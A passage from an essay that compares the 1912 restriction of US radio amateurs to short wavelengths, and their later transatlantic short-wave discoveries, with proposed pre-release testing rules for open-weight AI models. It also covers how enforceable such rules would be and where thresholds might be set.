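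Radio engineers of the time believed that only long waves travelled far, so they thought the amateurs had been left with nothing of value. The limit may have been an enthusiast's idea. In February, Gernsback (1912), the publisher of *Modern Electrics*, proposed restricting amateurs to wavelengths of up to 200 metres and power of up to one kilowatt, so that complaints about them would stop. He later claimed to have suggested the limit first. He also wanted amateurs to have everything above 1,000 metres, but Congress did not grant this.

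The restriction made the hobby harder but did not end it. According to *United States Early Radio History* (2007), the 200-metre wavelength had a limited range, and the amateurs organised to overcome it. In 1914 they founded the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), whose members passed messages from station to station. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government shut down every amateur station, and amateurs could not transmit again until 1919.

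The ARRL then tried to show that low-powered amateur stations could reach Europe. Its first attempt failed, and for the second it sent Paul Godley, a receiver designer, to Ardrossan in Scotland, where he listened from a tent. On 11 December 1921, according to ARRL's *Transatlantic Tests Mark 99th Anniversary* (2020), he heard a station in Greenwich, Connecticut. *Crossings III*, a history of amateur radio, counts twenty-six stations whose signals crossed the Atlantic during his stay. Professional engineers had been certain that amateurs could not do it. The ARRL's secretary wrote that they must now be wondering "why they put in 200-kilowatt machines".

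Greenwich had transmitted at 230 to 235 metres, slightly above the ordinary amateur limit. Amateurs made a larger discovery when they moved to much shorter waves. In November 1923 Léon Deloy in Nice exchanged messages with a station in Connecticut for almost two hours on a wavelength near 100 metres, according to *Transatlantic Tests 4*, from the RSGB, Britain's national amateur radio society. In October 1924 Frank Bell, on his family's sheep station in New Zealand, reached another amateur in London. Short waves travel so far because a layer of electrically charged atoms high in the atmosphere reflects them to the ground well beyond the horizon.

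The limit may not have led to the discovery. Congress did not know that short waves were valuable, and the amateurs might have found this out sooner if they had been free to choose their wavelengths. Guglielmo Marconi's company was also looking, and tested waves of about 97 metres over long distances in 1923. The government had by then reserved the wavelengths below 150 metres, so the American stations that contacted Deloy needed special licences. It opened four shorter bands to amateurs in July 1924.

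The safer conclusion is that a hobby can survive a restriction that targets the harm itself, leaves a large area unrestricted and allows exceptions for experiments. Amodei's proposal is similar in that it would exempt weaker models. That exemption would cover much of what outsiders have achieved in AI. Muon, for example, came from a contest to train a model of 124 million weights.

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to enforcement:

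| Rule for radio in 1912 | Why it could work | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on wavelength and power | An inspector could measure both | Testers have to judge how dangerous a model is, and it may improve with a better harness |
| A licence for each station | A station gave itself away whenever it transmitted | Nobody knows who has a copy or what they do with it |
| Special licences for experiments | Officials could set the hours and conditions | Possible before release, but pointless afterwards |
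| Closure in wartime | Officials could find the station and remove the equipment | Impossible once people have copied the weights |

The harm was different too. An amateur radio operator who drowned out a distress call could cause deaths, but the interference ended when the operator stopped transmitting, whereas a virus would keep spreading after its maker stopped.

Any rule for open models would therefore have to take effect mostly before release. Khawam argues that export controls can't restore a developer's control over published weights, but can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right points in the chain. Chips are one such point, and Amodei's tests would be another.

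Tests would also need a threshold for which models to cover. Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single gaming card were six to twelve months behind the leading models. If that still holds, a fixed threshold set at the level of today's strongest models would cover new models for home computers within about a year. Regulators would then have to raise the threshold as defences improved, or start testing the models that hobbyists use.
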